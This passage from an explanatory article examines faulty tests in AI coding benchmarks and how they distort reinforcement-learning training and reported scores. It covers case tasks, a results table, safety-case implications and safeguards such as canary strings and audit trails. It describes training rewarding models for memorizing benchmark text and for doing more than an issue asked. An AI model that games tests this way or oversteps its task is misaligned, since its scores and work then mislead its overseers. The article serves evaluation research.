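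They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a method that gives it eight attempts at each task and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task, so the most unfair tasks do little harm. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved were faulty, but they produced almost no learning because nearly every attempt failed.

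Faulty tasks do more harm when the model sometimes solves them than when it never does. About 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved were faulty, and these faulty tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts that the model learned from. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but this leaves the more harmful ones in place.

One of these tasks, pandas-53409, requires a warning that a feature will be removed. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test accepts only the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training therefore reinforced the attempts that matched the original text, whether the model had remembered it or guessed it.

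Unfair tests can also teach a model to do more than it was asked. In moto-5137, the test requires a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked but received no reward. The only attempt that received a reward did more than the issue asked.

For comparison, the team trained the same model on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. They had removed the faulty tasks or, less often, repaired them by adding the missing requirement to the description. The scores are averages over three training runs:

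| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results on both benchmarks, but the gains over the original tasks were small (2.4 and 2.7 points), and individual runs overlapped. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could solve, which may explain part of the gain. The verdicts are less certain on the tasks that matter most, those the model sometimes solved. When two of the researchers checked 37 flagged tests from these tasks, they both agreed with the flag in only 25 cases. The real advantage of the audited tasks could also be larger than measured, because the two benchmarks in the table have unfair tests of their own. If training on the original tasks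 taught the model to imitate the original projects, that may have raised its scores on these benchmarks.

About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests in the audited tasks were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of those wrong patches, but the model trained with the new tests scored about the same. This result doesn't rule out harm from false acceptances in training, because the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and the benchmarks used to score the model also accept wrong patches.

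### Scores in safety decisions

OpenAI, which uses coding scores in its Preparedness Framework, wrote in July 2026 that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. If unfair tests lower the score of a model that has not memorized the benchmark, a company might release it with too few safeguards. Memorizing the benchmark raises a model's score without making it better at unfamiliar work, which could lead to unnecessary restrictions or draw attention away from a more capable model. In its two posts, OpenAI does not name a decision that a faulty score changed.

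### Safeguards for published data

Benchmark makers can avoid contamination by writing tasks in private. OpenAI recommends this and cites GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. Private tasks are also hard for outsiders to check. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic and Cursor, like OpenAI, have announced models with scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can examine.

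An easier compromise is to publish some tasks and keep a comparable set private. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them. But fewer people read private tests, so faults in them last longer. Private tests can also be unfair. If one requires the name `edit_only` and the task doesn't give it, models that could have memorized the name from a public test will fail, so their scores will be too low instead of too high.

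Benchmark makers who publish their tasks can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets AI developers find the files and filter them out of their training data. Both take almost no effort, but filtering works only if developers do it and copies of the files keep the string. It also does little for tasks taken from public projects, because the original pages don't contain the string. For example, a canary string in SWE-bench would not have kept Django's release notes out of GPT-5.2's training data.

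Once makers find faults in a benchmark, they can release a corrected version and rescore the models on it. Readers then need to know which version a score refers to. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that the original SWE-bench paper doesn't clearly state a release tag or grader version. For the TestJack audit, Yao and colleagues recorded the exact revisions of the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro data they used, because the number of wrong patches an auditor finds depends on the version.

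One round of fixes is rarely enough. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, an automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers revised them until about 700 tasks passed, but the next round of audits flagged 200.

If only the tests have changed, the benchmark's makers can rescore models at little cost by running the new tests on stored patches. If the specification has changed, every model has to attempt the task again. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI reports for Claude Opus 5, a full run of Verified costs about $645, and the leaderboard has 88 entries. Some scores can't be updated because companies have withdrawn the models.

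Ganhotra's rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" would give readers the information to judge this themselves. Companies already disclose a little. OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its screens had flagged some problems. Ganhotra objects that the companies still report the scores.

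An audit trail takes work to produce, and publishing part of it can undermine the benchmark. Ganhotra wants it to include the unstated details that the tests require, but future models could learn the answers from a public list of those details. Benchmark makers could publish which tasks are faulty and a second score that excludes them, show the details privately to outside auditors, and release those details when they retire the benchmark. Until then, most readers would have to trust the auditors.
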